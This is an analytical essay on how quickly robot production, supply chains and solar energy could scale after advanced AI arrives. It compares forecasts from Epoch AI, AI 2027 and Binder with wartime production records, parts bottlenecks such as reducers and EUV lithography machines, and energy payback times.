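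In Counterpoint's count for the first half of the year, only 13% of these robots, or about 2,900, went to manufacturing, while more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people, so those 2,900 could do the work of roughly 1,400 workers. The growth in the third quarter came mostly from parks, shops and other public places. Demand for robot performers could run out long before output reached millions a year. But makers have had little reason to build highly automated production lines yet, so more useful robots could bring investment that keeps the trend going.

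Market analysts expect growth to slow. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China. Growing from 54,000 in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030 would mean doubling about every 15 months. But such forecasts can be too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell about 28,000 humanoids in 2026, and Counterpoint's worldwide count had passed that by the end of September. The bank excludes robots that companies make for their own use, which may explain part of the difference.

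### Tanks, planes, rubber and shells

All these forecasts assume an ordinary market. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand would jump. To estimate how much faster production could then grow, Epoch AI compared how many times output multiplied each year before and after a war suddenly raised demand for a product, in six cases. The last column gives the doubling time for the growth rate after demand rose.

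| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
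| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Epoch AI concludes that a demand shock speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. This range covers tanks, planes and shells, but leaves out drones (1.2 times) and rubber (4.7 times). Rubber grew so quickly partly because there was almost no synthetic rubber industry to begin with, and building one still took four years, even with massive government funding. The drone figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own account, in which makers went from small workshops to producing more than 2 million drones a year.

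Epoch AI estimates how a shock would speed up robot production by multiplying each product's current annual growth factor by 1.4 or 2.2. Output of four-legged robots now multiplies by 2.3 a year, so a shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1. Epoch AI estimates that their output would then double every 5 to 8 months, and that output of arms, wheeled robots and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

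For slow-growing products, this method shortens the doubling time by much more than a factor of 2.2. Output of robotic arms grows by only 9% a year, so it takes eight years to double. Multiplying the annual growth factor of 1.09 by 2.2 cuts that to under ten months, whereas dividing eight years by 2.2 would still leave nearly four years. Output of rubber and shells was flat before the shock and grew quickly afterwards, which supports Epoch AI's method. But with so few cases, the result for robotic arms is a rough guess.

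It is also unclear whether robot production would grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that could replace manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so manufacturers could raise more money and would try harder to get around shortages. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and few governments would force them to build robots for commercial customers. American industry also had idle plants and workers in 1940, after a decade of depression. And a car plant of that time probably had more in common with a tank plant than a modern car plant has with a humanoid robot factory.

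### How long new factories take

Output can't grow much faster than its existing trend until new factories open. Epoch AI estimates that a robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, compared with 10 to 12 months normally. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Binder's figure of 168 days for the same plant presumably covers only the building's construction. Installing precision equipment, testing the production line and training workers take up much of the time.

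Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, converted a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Conversion saves little time in China, where a new factory can be built just as fast.

To show the effect of the delay, Epoch AI supposes that the shock comes at the end of 2027. By then humanoid output would be about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. The latest counts are consistent with this. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 a year, which would grow to about 230,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled every nine months. The next table assumes that output keeps doubling at this rate until new factories open, and that growth then speeds up.

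| Delay before growth speeds up | Humanoids a year by the end of 2030, growth 1.4 times faster | The same, growth 2.2 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 million | 34 million |
| One year | 6 million | 15 million |
| Two years | 4.5 million | 7 million |
| Three years | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |

The top row roughly matches the 10 to 30 million that Epoch AI gets from the historical cases alone. Its final estimates are lower because it assumes that companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and would run short of parts, especially precision gears. It considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The "clearly achievable" range is cautious, since output would pass 3 million if it simply kept doubling every nine months.

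Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or about 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Shanghai, which seems manageable. This estimate is based on RoboFab, a humanoid plant run by the American company Agility, which has 70,000 square feet of floor and aims to make 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot a year of a car plant. RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends mainly on the comparison with cars.

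Staffing is less certain. Epoch AI suggests that all these plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, based on battery and car factories. RoboFab's planned workforce is 500 people, and at that ratio the plants would need nearly 800,000.

### A million robots a month

The factories in *AI 2027* make robots at a rate of 12 million a year by the end of 2028, and in the scenario's other ending they are on course to do so by the middle of that year. This is not much more than Epoch AI's plausible range of 5 to 10 million, which covers only humanoids. Epoch AI's central estimate for quadrupeds would add another 8 to 15 million. The *AI 2027* figure covers every new kind of robot, including vehicles and factory machines.

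Epoch AI and *AI 2027* disagree mainly about timing. Epoch AI allows three years from the demand shock, and *AI 2027* allows about one. The number of years matters more than the dates, because the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, no longer expects superintelligence so soon. Its *AI 2040* scenario puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene.

Most of the difference comes from assuming that superintelligent managers could convert industry about five times faster than in the Second World War, which would fit five years of wartime growth into one. The next table starts from Epoch AI's figure of 200,000 humanoids a year and shows the annual production rate after 12 months.

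| Pace of growth | At the wartime pace | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks | 380,000 | 5 million |
| American fighter planes | 560,000 | 34 million |
| American tanks | 890,000 | 360 million |

At the wartime pace of fighter plane production, robot output would stay below a million a year, less than a tenth of the 12 million in *AI 2027*. Reaching 12 million would take about four times that pace, so the forecast's factor of five is more than enough. With a factor of two, output would be only 1.6 million. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't do this calculation, which treats all 12 million robots as humanoids, but it shows how heavily the forecast depends on a factor that Kokotajlo calls a guess.

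The estimate that a tenth of America's car factories could make 100,000 robots a month assumes they would make one robot in place of each car, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for floor space. Human managers can convert a plant in 6 to 10 months, so floor space alone might not prevent production from reaching a million robots a month within a year. Expanding hundreds of suppliers at the same time would be harder, and a fivefold speed-up would matter most there.

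Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that AI could manage this. Nearly a million superintelligent AIs would tell workers by phone exactly which pieces to install, while others tracked every supplier's deliveries. They also cite a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. They discount this heavily, and say they would otherwise forecast much faster growth. The discount is sensible, because a data centre consists largely of equipment that other companies have already made, and installing chips faster doesn't speed up their production.

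A commenter in the forum discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* makes a similar case using rockets. SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, even though both face the same physical bottlenecks, and the commenter guesses that humanoid output could reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. The comparison does show that management matters a great deal. But Blue Origin is slow and American war production was exceptionally fast, so SpaceX's lead over Blue Origin is weak evidence that robot production could be five times faster than war production. Reaching a billion a year in that time would also require output to double every month, starting from 200,000.

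### People did the building

None of these records shows how fast robots could multiply if they did most of the work. People built and staffed the wartime factories, and the tanks made there couldn't help produce more tanks. Epoch AI deliberately leaves out robots that build robots and assumes ordinary human managers throughout. It expects such robots to shorten its timelines, but only after the first few waves of production. Even in *AI 2027*, making a million robots a month depends on human workers directed by AI.

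War production also grew by taking steel, factories and workers from the rest of the economy. American fighter output doubled every eight months, but the country's total output rose by only about three quarters between 1940 and 1944, a doubling time of about five years. For several years, robot output could likewise grow much faster than the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply it.

Replacing the workers in robot factories would make little difference by itself. Plants that employ 120,000 people and make 10 million humanoids a year could replace all their workers, one for one, with less than five days' output. At RoboFab's planned staffing level, this would take about a month's output. The larger gains would have to come from robots that build factories and make parts and materials.

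Humanoids have barely started on that work. Counterpoint reports that Tesla and the American company Figure AI plan to use robots on the lines that make their humanoids. Factories and warehouses took 18% of new humanoids in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% in 2027.

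## Which parts of the supply chain a self-replicating industry must make itself

A factory where robots do all the work still depends on people if it buys its gears, motors and computer chips from human industry. It can keep doubling only as long as its suppliers keep up. Some parts are easy to buy in almost any quantity and others have substitutes, but a few could limit growth unless robots can make them too.

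### The arithmetic of imports

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of a copy of itself by weight, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. That takes 1,023 copies and about 4,100 tonnes of imports, half of them during the last doubling.

Now suppose that suppliers can deliver only M tonnes a year. If c is the factory's closure, here 0.96, the limit on growth is:

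new capacity per year ≤ M / (1 − c)

If 4% of the mass of each 100-tonne factory must be imported, 400 tonnes of imports a year are enough to build 400/0.04 = 10,000 tonnes of factories, or 100 new factories a year. If the industry starts with one factory and the number doubles every year, it reaches this limit in the eighth year.

| End of year | Factories with unlimited imports | Factories with 400 tonnes of imports a year | Growth during the year with limited imports |
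|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 100% |
| 8 | 256 | 228 | 78% |
| 9 | 512 | 328 | 44% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 428 | 30% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 928 | 12% |

From the eighth year on, growth is linear. Raising closure to 99% would allow 400 new factories a year, but would delay the switch to linear growth by only two years. To keep doubling on a fixed supply of imports, the factories would have to halve the imported share each time their number doubled.

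The limit is stricter if imported parts wear out. If they last ten years, no more than 4,000 tonnes can be in use at once, which is enough for 1,000 factories, so growth eventually stops. Human labour limits growth in the same way, because a factory needs it continuously. If each factory needs ten people for repairs and only 1,000 people are available, no more than 100 factories can run, however many the robots build.

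*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a lunar plan, first published in 2013, that raises closure in steps. The targets are to make 90%, 95%, 99% and finally 100% of the electronics on the Moon over four generations of machines. In the paper's model, if the Moon never makes its own chips, the weight of chips launched from Earth grows exponentially, and the launches become too expensive within a few decades. The fourth generation therefore builds lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and are controlled by chips from Earth. The fifth generation makes its own chips.

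In the slower version of the plan, the industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make everything, and only then grows quickly, so it needs only 12 tonnes from Earth instead of 41. Waiting is a sensible way to reduce imports, but the plan assumes that a couple of decades of progress in robotics will let robots build lithography machines as easily as people do. Metzger and colleagues don't estimate what developing this technology would cost.

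### Every kind of part, enough of each, and in time

Full closure requires a factory to make every kind of part in its copy, to make enough of each, and to finish them in time. A factory can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose each copy needs 10,000 ball bearings and the owners want a copy every year. A factory whose only grinding machine makes 5,000 bearings a year can make every kind of part, but a copy takes two years. A second grinding machine solves the problem, but the copy must then include two grinding machines.

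Adding machines doesn't shorten the time it takes to make a single item. An advanced chip spends about three months in production. If factories doubled every month, the chips for today's new factories would have had to enter production when there were only an eighth as many factories. The chip industry could still supply them, but it would have to be much larger relative to the rest of the economy than if chips took a day to make.

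### Why trade helps a small robot economy more than a large one

The robot economy in *AI 2027* benefits less from trade as it grows, and by 2029 one of the few jobs left for people is finding disused machinery and selling it for scrap.

To estimate when trade stops helping, suppose a robot economy doubles every year and imports 4% of its new capital by value. The human economy's capital is worth roughly three years of its output. When the robot economy has 1% as much capital as the human one, its imports take about 0.1% of human output. When the two have equal capital, the imports take 12%, and three doublings later they take nearly all human output.

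Shortages would appear much earlier than this because the imports would be the hardest products to make. If they all came from industries that account for 1% of human output, the robot economy would need everything those industries produce once it reached a twelfth of the size of the human economy. Human suppliers would presumably expand to meet the orders, so their speed of expansion matters more than their current output.

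### Precision gears and other robot parts

The part most likely to run short first is a gearbox called a reducer. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Epoch AI calculated how many robots the world's present output of each part could supply if no other industry bought any:

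| Part | Humanoids a year | Four-legged robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | – |
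| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

The first limit is about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, because manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each robot uses six. Cycloidal reducers give the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot. If humanoid output doubles every nine months from its latest level, it will reach 500,000 a year near the end of 2028. The real limit is lower because robotic arms and other machines also use reducers. However, Epoch AI thinks its figures for parts other than reducers are probably too low, since few manufacturers publish their output.

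The highest limit on humanoid output is only nine times the lowest, or just over three doublings. If robot output doubled every year, ending the shortage of planetary and cycloidal reducers would allow one more year of growth before strain wave reducers also ran short. Making 12 million humanoids a year, the rate in *AI 2027*, would require 24 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers and nearly three times today's output of servo motors.

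Production of reducers should be fairly easy to expand. They must be made to within thousandths of a millimetre, which is demanding but much less precise than the millionths chipmakers work to. Reducer factories don't need clean rooms, and many Chinese suppliers are close to the robot makers they sell to. Epoch AI expects output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, or to grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly jumped. Growing 10- to 30-fold over five years means doubling every 12 to 18 months, which is close to the growth rates Binder calculated for the whole economy.

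Robot designers can also use fewer reducers by choosing simple grippers over dexterous hands. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers a robot needs, and their finger joints take very small ones that existing suppliers may struggle to make in quantity. Warehouse work doesn't usually need such hands, and better software has let robots do precise jobs with simple grippers. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a hook of two rigid fingers, and that a tool can be bolted straight onto a robot arm.

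Cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings are much less of a problem. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them.

### Machine tools

Expanding the supply of gears and screws requires more machine tools, which cut and grind metal. These tools contain gears, ball screws, servo motors and position sensors, so they compete with robots for parts. Epoch AI assumes in its limits that robots get the entire supply, which would leave no ball screws for the machine tools needed to make more.

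A robot economy would have to make machine tools itself, because it would need so many of them. Binder says the machine tools needed to build automated factories are in short supply. In the transition model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery output still doubles within months, because a growing economy can quickly direct a lot of steel, electronics and existing machine tools to such a small industry.

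The model may understate the difficulty of making the most precise machines, because it treats machinery as one broad category. A factory that can build an ordinary lathe can't necessarily build a gear grinder accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. A few specialised firms make such grinders, mostly in Japan, Germany and Switzerland, and skilled workers still finish some of the critical surfaces by hand. A shortage of these precise machines would probably slow the first few doublings more than the later ones, since accurate machine tools can help make more of their kind.

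### Chips and the machines that make them

Production of the most advanced chips is harder to expand. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can cost $300 million each. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines (RTÉ report on ASML's results). ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 48 in 2025.

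ASML plans to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and has been studying a further 30% for 2028. At that pace, yearly output doubles every 2.6 years. The number of machines in use grows more slowly. Chipmakers had roughly 300 at the end of 2025, and deliveries of 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years would not quite double that number. Chip output can grow somewhat faster than the number of machines because ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more silicon wafers.

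Strong demand hasn't yet made ASML expand much faster. Earlier in 2026, the company expected to ship 60 machines that year and to have capacity for 80 in 2027. It has since raised both figures by about five. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, it is adding the capacity by shortening tests, converting research space to production and clearing bottlenecks at suppliers. ASML can make the first two gains only once.

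The same report describes the 2027 machines as nearly fully booked, with many orders placed for 2028, so a new customer could wait well over a year. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive said in October that planned supply would fall short of demand in both years. Some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and ASML was looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase. These plans show how quickly a profitable monopoly expands for ordinary customers. A government or a very rich AI company might pay for a much faster expansion, but nobody has tested how much that would help.

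An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors that the German firm Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre. An industry that copied the machine would also have to copy the mirror workshop and hundreds of other specialised suppliers. Chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its plants in Taiwan take about two years.

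Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised chips as a possible bottleneck. One of them thought it might be hard to double the output of the most advanced chips every year with today's technology, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder, who considers chips a small share of the capital needed, replied that a robot economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. The reader answered that extra spending might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry quickly, and that a chip shortage might arrive by the fourth doubling instead of the first.

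Much of this disagreement is over how much computing it takes to replace a worker. In Binder's central estimate, one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers, so replacing all 160 million American workers would take 1.2 million servers, or about 10 million chips. An EUV machine can expose roughly a million wafers a year, counting a wafer once for each layer. With 20 layers per wafer and 50 large chips on each wafer, one machine could print 2.5 million chips a year, so four machines could print all 10 million in a year. The next table assumes that the economy then doubles every year and that the 300 EUV machines that existed at the end of 2025 print only these chips.

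| Computing needed per worker | Chips to automate an economy the size of America's | EUV machines needed to print them in a year | First doubling that 300 machines could not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's central estimate | 10 million | 4 | Eighth |
| 10 times as much | 100 million | 40 | Fourth |
| 100 times as much | 1 billion | 400 | First |

These figures are rough and leave out memory chips, and phone and computer makers would not give up their share of the machines. Based on these figures, Binder seems to be right if his computing estimate is roughly correct, because several doublings would leave time to build more chip factories. But that estimate is very uncertain, and if the true value is near the top of the plausible range, the shortage would begin before the economy was fully automated.

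A robot economy would have some substitutes for EUV lithography machines. The chips that run motors, sensors and factory machines are mostly older designs, which chipmakers can print with simpler machines. ASML will ship about 130 machines of one such type in 2026, twice as many as its EUV machines. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made fairly advanced processors without EUV by exposing each layer several times, although this is slower and ruins more chips. The AI that directs the robots could run on such processors, but it would need more of them and more electricity.

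### Motors and magnets

Most compact, powerful motors use magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. If a humanoid needs 3 kilograms of them, 10 million humanoids would need 30,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth of what the world makes in a year. The immediate risk is political, because China makes about nine tenths of these magnets. After it began requiring export licences in April 2025, several carmakers elsewhere had to stop production lines.

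Over several doublings, the main difficulty would be getting enough dysprosium, a metal that keeps the magnets working at high temperatures. It makes up 2–4% of such magnets and comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. It is plentiful in the ground, but always mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, meeting five to ten times today's magnet demand would mean mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium and discarding or storing much of the rest. An economy ten times the size of today's would need seven times as much mining capital per tonne of dysprosium as today's does.

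Motor makers can do without rare earths. Ferrite magnets are mostly iron oxide, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so the motors must be larger. Many industrial motors have no permanent magnets. Designers could use these for pumps, conveyors and machine tools, where weight hardly matters, and save rare-earth magnets for robot limbs. Aluminium wire can also replace copper in motors, making them about 1.3 times as large and heavy. A magnet shortage would make robots heavier and less efficient, but probably wouldn't stop factories from doubling.

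### Refined metals and chemicals

A robot economy would need far too much steel and aluminium to rely on imports. Ore isn't a serious limit for either metal, but a growing economy would need more smelters and the power to run them. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Mines would probably expand more slowly than smelters, because companies have to find the ore, build roads and clear away the rock above it.

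Some rarer metals have no good substitute in a particular device, but another device can often do the same job. For example, one type of machine for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for at most 20 gigawatts of these machines, but an older type uses none.

Binder argues that mining is too small a part of the economy to slow growth much. This holds for copper or nickel, because higher prices make poorer ore worth mining, but it is weaker for materials that come from a few sites. Most of the quartz pure enough for the crucibles used to melt silicon for chips comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where a hurricane closed the mines in September 2024. A shortage would cost the chip industry far more than the quartz is worth, although manufacturers can make synthetic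 quartz at a higher price.

A robot economy would need large quantities of plastics, acids and lubricants, along with small amounts of thousands of specialised chemicals, such as the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. It could buy the specialised chemicals for a long time, because a few tonnes support a lot of production, but it would have to make the bulk ones. Most large chemical plants already run day and night, so raising output mostly requires new plants, which often take three to five years to build. NASA's lunar designers found that making one chemical usually requires several others, so it is hard to copy only part of the industry.

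### Repair and know-how

People also repair machines and know how to run them, and a robot economy can't easily stockpile either kind of help. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could survive without humans. They call AI self-sufficient if it could keep its machines running and keep increasing its own population after every human had died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

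Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of robots that already work. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots on a university campus, which seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. He expects the step from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

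Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings, so Lee's 10 to 20 years implies a doubling time of one to two years, which is fast by the standards of this debate. He and Cotra therefore disagree mostly about when good enough robots will exist. Cotra thinks poor control limits today's humanoids more than poor bodies do, and that AI progress could fix the control quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, and that they break too often.

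Robots must last long enough to cost less than the workers they replace. At Binder's prices, a $30,000 robot replaces four workers who together earn $280,000 a year. Replacing the robot every week would cost about $1.6 million a year. It would cost the same as the workers if it lasted 39 days, and about a tenth as much if it lasted a year. Robots therefore have to last much longer than the prototypes Lee describes, which need repairs after a few days, but not nearly as long as people, who can work for decades.

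Robots would also have to do the repairs themselves, often in awkward places. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot for it. By Binder's reasoning, if people still had to do 1% of all the work, output could grow 100-fold before workers ran out. But that work is scattered around the world. A mine in Chile needs somebody on site, and fibre-optic cables need people to climb poles and crawl under buildings. Workers freed from other jobs would have to move to these places, so shortages would probably appear well before the 100-fold limit.

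Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She asks whether a thousand people could be enough if AI directed them through cameras and earpieces while robots did most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions. Neither has a detailed count, and Cotra says somebody should map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs over time.

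AI could supply know-how before robots can do the physical work. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin with people working under AI direction, with robots replacing them later. But many experts know things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them.

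Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so valuable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Both seem plausible while the experts are still at work and can show the AI what they do. But experiments would be slow if each wafer took three months to finish, even if AI ran many at once and learned more from each. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the further problem that companies have a strong reason to automate chip factories but much less reason to automate the many small suppliers behind them. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would take over those jobs together, much as language models learned many kinds of office work at once. If so, these suppliers would be among the last parts of the chain to stop needing people.

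### Which parts would limit growth most

The table ranks the parts roughly by how soon and how severely they would limit attempts to double a robot economy every year. The ranking is partly a matter of judgement and leaves out the power supply.

| Part of the supply chain | Buy, substitute or make | When it would begin to limit doubling | How hard it is to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and other work on site | Make robots that can do it | Immediately, until robots can do nearly all of it | Very hard; limits the total size of the economy as well as its growth |
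| Advanced chips and lithography machines | Buy at first, then make; older chips can do some jobs | Between the first and eighth doubling, depending on the computing needed per worker | Very hard; ASML's planned output doubles every 2.6 years |
| Machine tools | Make | During the first few doublings | Moderate, but harder for the most precise machines |
| Reducers | Buy, then make; simpler robots need fewer | Below 500,000 humanoids a year, possibly by late 2028 | Moderate; output could double every 12–18 months if demand jumped |
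| Screws, sensors and servo motors | Buy, then make | At roughly 1–5 million humanoids a year | Moderate |
| Bulk chemicals and refined metals | Make | Once existing plants have no spare capacity | Moderate for metals, harder for chemicals because plants take years to build |
| Strong magnets | Buy, then substitute in most motors | At several times today's demand, or sooner if China restricts exports | Moderate; substitutes make motors larger |
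| Copper, nickel and other scarce metals | Make, or substitute | When the economy is about five to ten times its present size | Fairly easy at first, then increasingly costly |
| Cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings | Buy | After at least a tenfold increase in robot production | Easy |

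## How quickly an energy supply could rebuild itself

Mines, smelters, chip factories and robots all need power, so a robot economy can keep doubling only if its energy supply doubles too. How fast the energy supply can double depends on the energy payback time, the time an energy system takes to deliver as much energy as it took to build.

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. Ten of these panels deliver enough energy each day to make one more. If the owners spend all the power on making panels, the number grows at a rate of 0.1 a day, and it can't grow faster however cheap labour, land and machinery become. In general:

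g ≤ 1 / energy payback time

At a growth rate of 0.1 a day, the panels double in 0.693 ÷ 0.1, or about seven days. If half their power goes to other uses, doubling takes at least two weeks.

### Today's solar panels

Real panels take much longer than ten days to repay their energy. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives about a year for current silicon systems, depending on the location. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) gives 0.5 to 1.2 years for large American solar farms, with 0.6 as the benchmark. Payback is much faster in sunnier places, so the same kind of rooftop system takes 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. With a payback time of one year, the energy supply could double every eight months at best.

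These figures probably understate how long solar panels would take to pay back their energy in an economy that ran entirely on electricity. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual practice of measuring payback in primary energy, counting each unit of electricity as the roughly 2.5 units of fuel energy a power station would burn to make it. This is useful for estimating fuel savings, but an electric furnace can't run on the fuel a solar panel saves.

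If panel makers used only electricity, the convention would not change the payback time, because it would raise the energy going in and the energy coming out by the same factor. If they used only heat from fuel, and electric heaters replaced that heat unit for unit, a payback time of 0.6 years would become 1.5 years. The true figure is between these two, and it is falling because panel makers keep saving material. For example, manufacturers are recycling more of their silicon, according to the first update since 2020 to a widely used set of factory data (pv magazine, *IEA-PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments*, 2026).

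In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, published in June 2026, Binder reaches a similar figure from the American input-output tables. He calculates how long each industry would take to make the amount of its own product needed for its expansion, including what other industries use in supplying it. He assumes that robots do all the work and that factories run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance.

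| Industry | Payback time with today's energy | Payback time with solar power and no fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

Today a power station takes a month to generate as much electricity as was used to build it, because most of the energy used to make its steel and concrete comes from burning fuel. In the electrified economy that energy comes from electricity too. Electricity generation then takes about 1.6 years to produce as much as its own construction uses, by far the longest of any industry. On its own this would limit growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy grows more slowly, at 0.48 a year, because it has to expand every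 other industry as well.

A growth rate of 0.48 per year means a doubling time of 17 months, ignoring construction lags. Binder has separately estimated that without fossil fuels, at today's costs, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one, which seems about right once lags are added.

### A solar power system built to last one year

Binder then asks how much faster an energy supply could grow after decades of engineering progress, but without machines that build things atom by atom. He chooses solar power because fossil fuels would run out and nuclear plants take a long time to build.

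Today's panels are heavy mostly because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designs his to last one year, since an economy that doubles every few weeks has little use for old equipment. His panel is a plastic film that a machine unrolls across the ground and staples down. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, a little more than office paper, while an ordinary glass panel weighs about a hundred times as much. The plastic encloses two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well. The layers form a tandem cell, in which the top one captures visible light and the bottom one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, and most of the energy needed to make the panel goes into the plastic and the coatings that keep out moisture.

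A square metre of solar panel takes 4.1 megajoules to make. Sunlight at a good site averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. At 25% efficiency, and with a fifth of the output lost to dust, heat and wiring, the panel delivers an average of 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day. It therefore takes about 28 hours to deliver as much energy as was used to make it.

The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panel. Copper cables collect the current, and a converter raises the voltage for long-distance lines. These lines are bare aluminium conductors on steel towers, carrying direct current at plus and minus 500,000 volts relative to ground. A higher voltage would allow thinner conductors but would need taller towers. To supply power at night, Binder uses batteries that turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55%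 of the energy put into them, while lithium-ion batteries return 85–90%. However, lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much material for the same storage.

| Length of power line | Energy payback time without storage | With storage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

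Storage is worth building on long routes because without it the line has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of line, the system generates as much energy as it took to make its materials in about ten days. The line accounts for more than half of that time and the panels for about a sixth, so moving factories closer to the solar fields would shorten it more than improving the panels.

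### The least energy that materials can take

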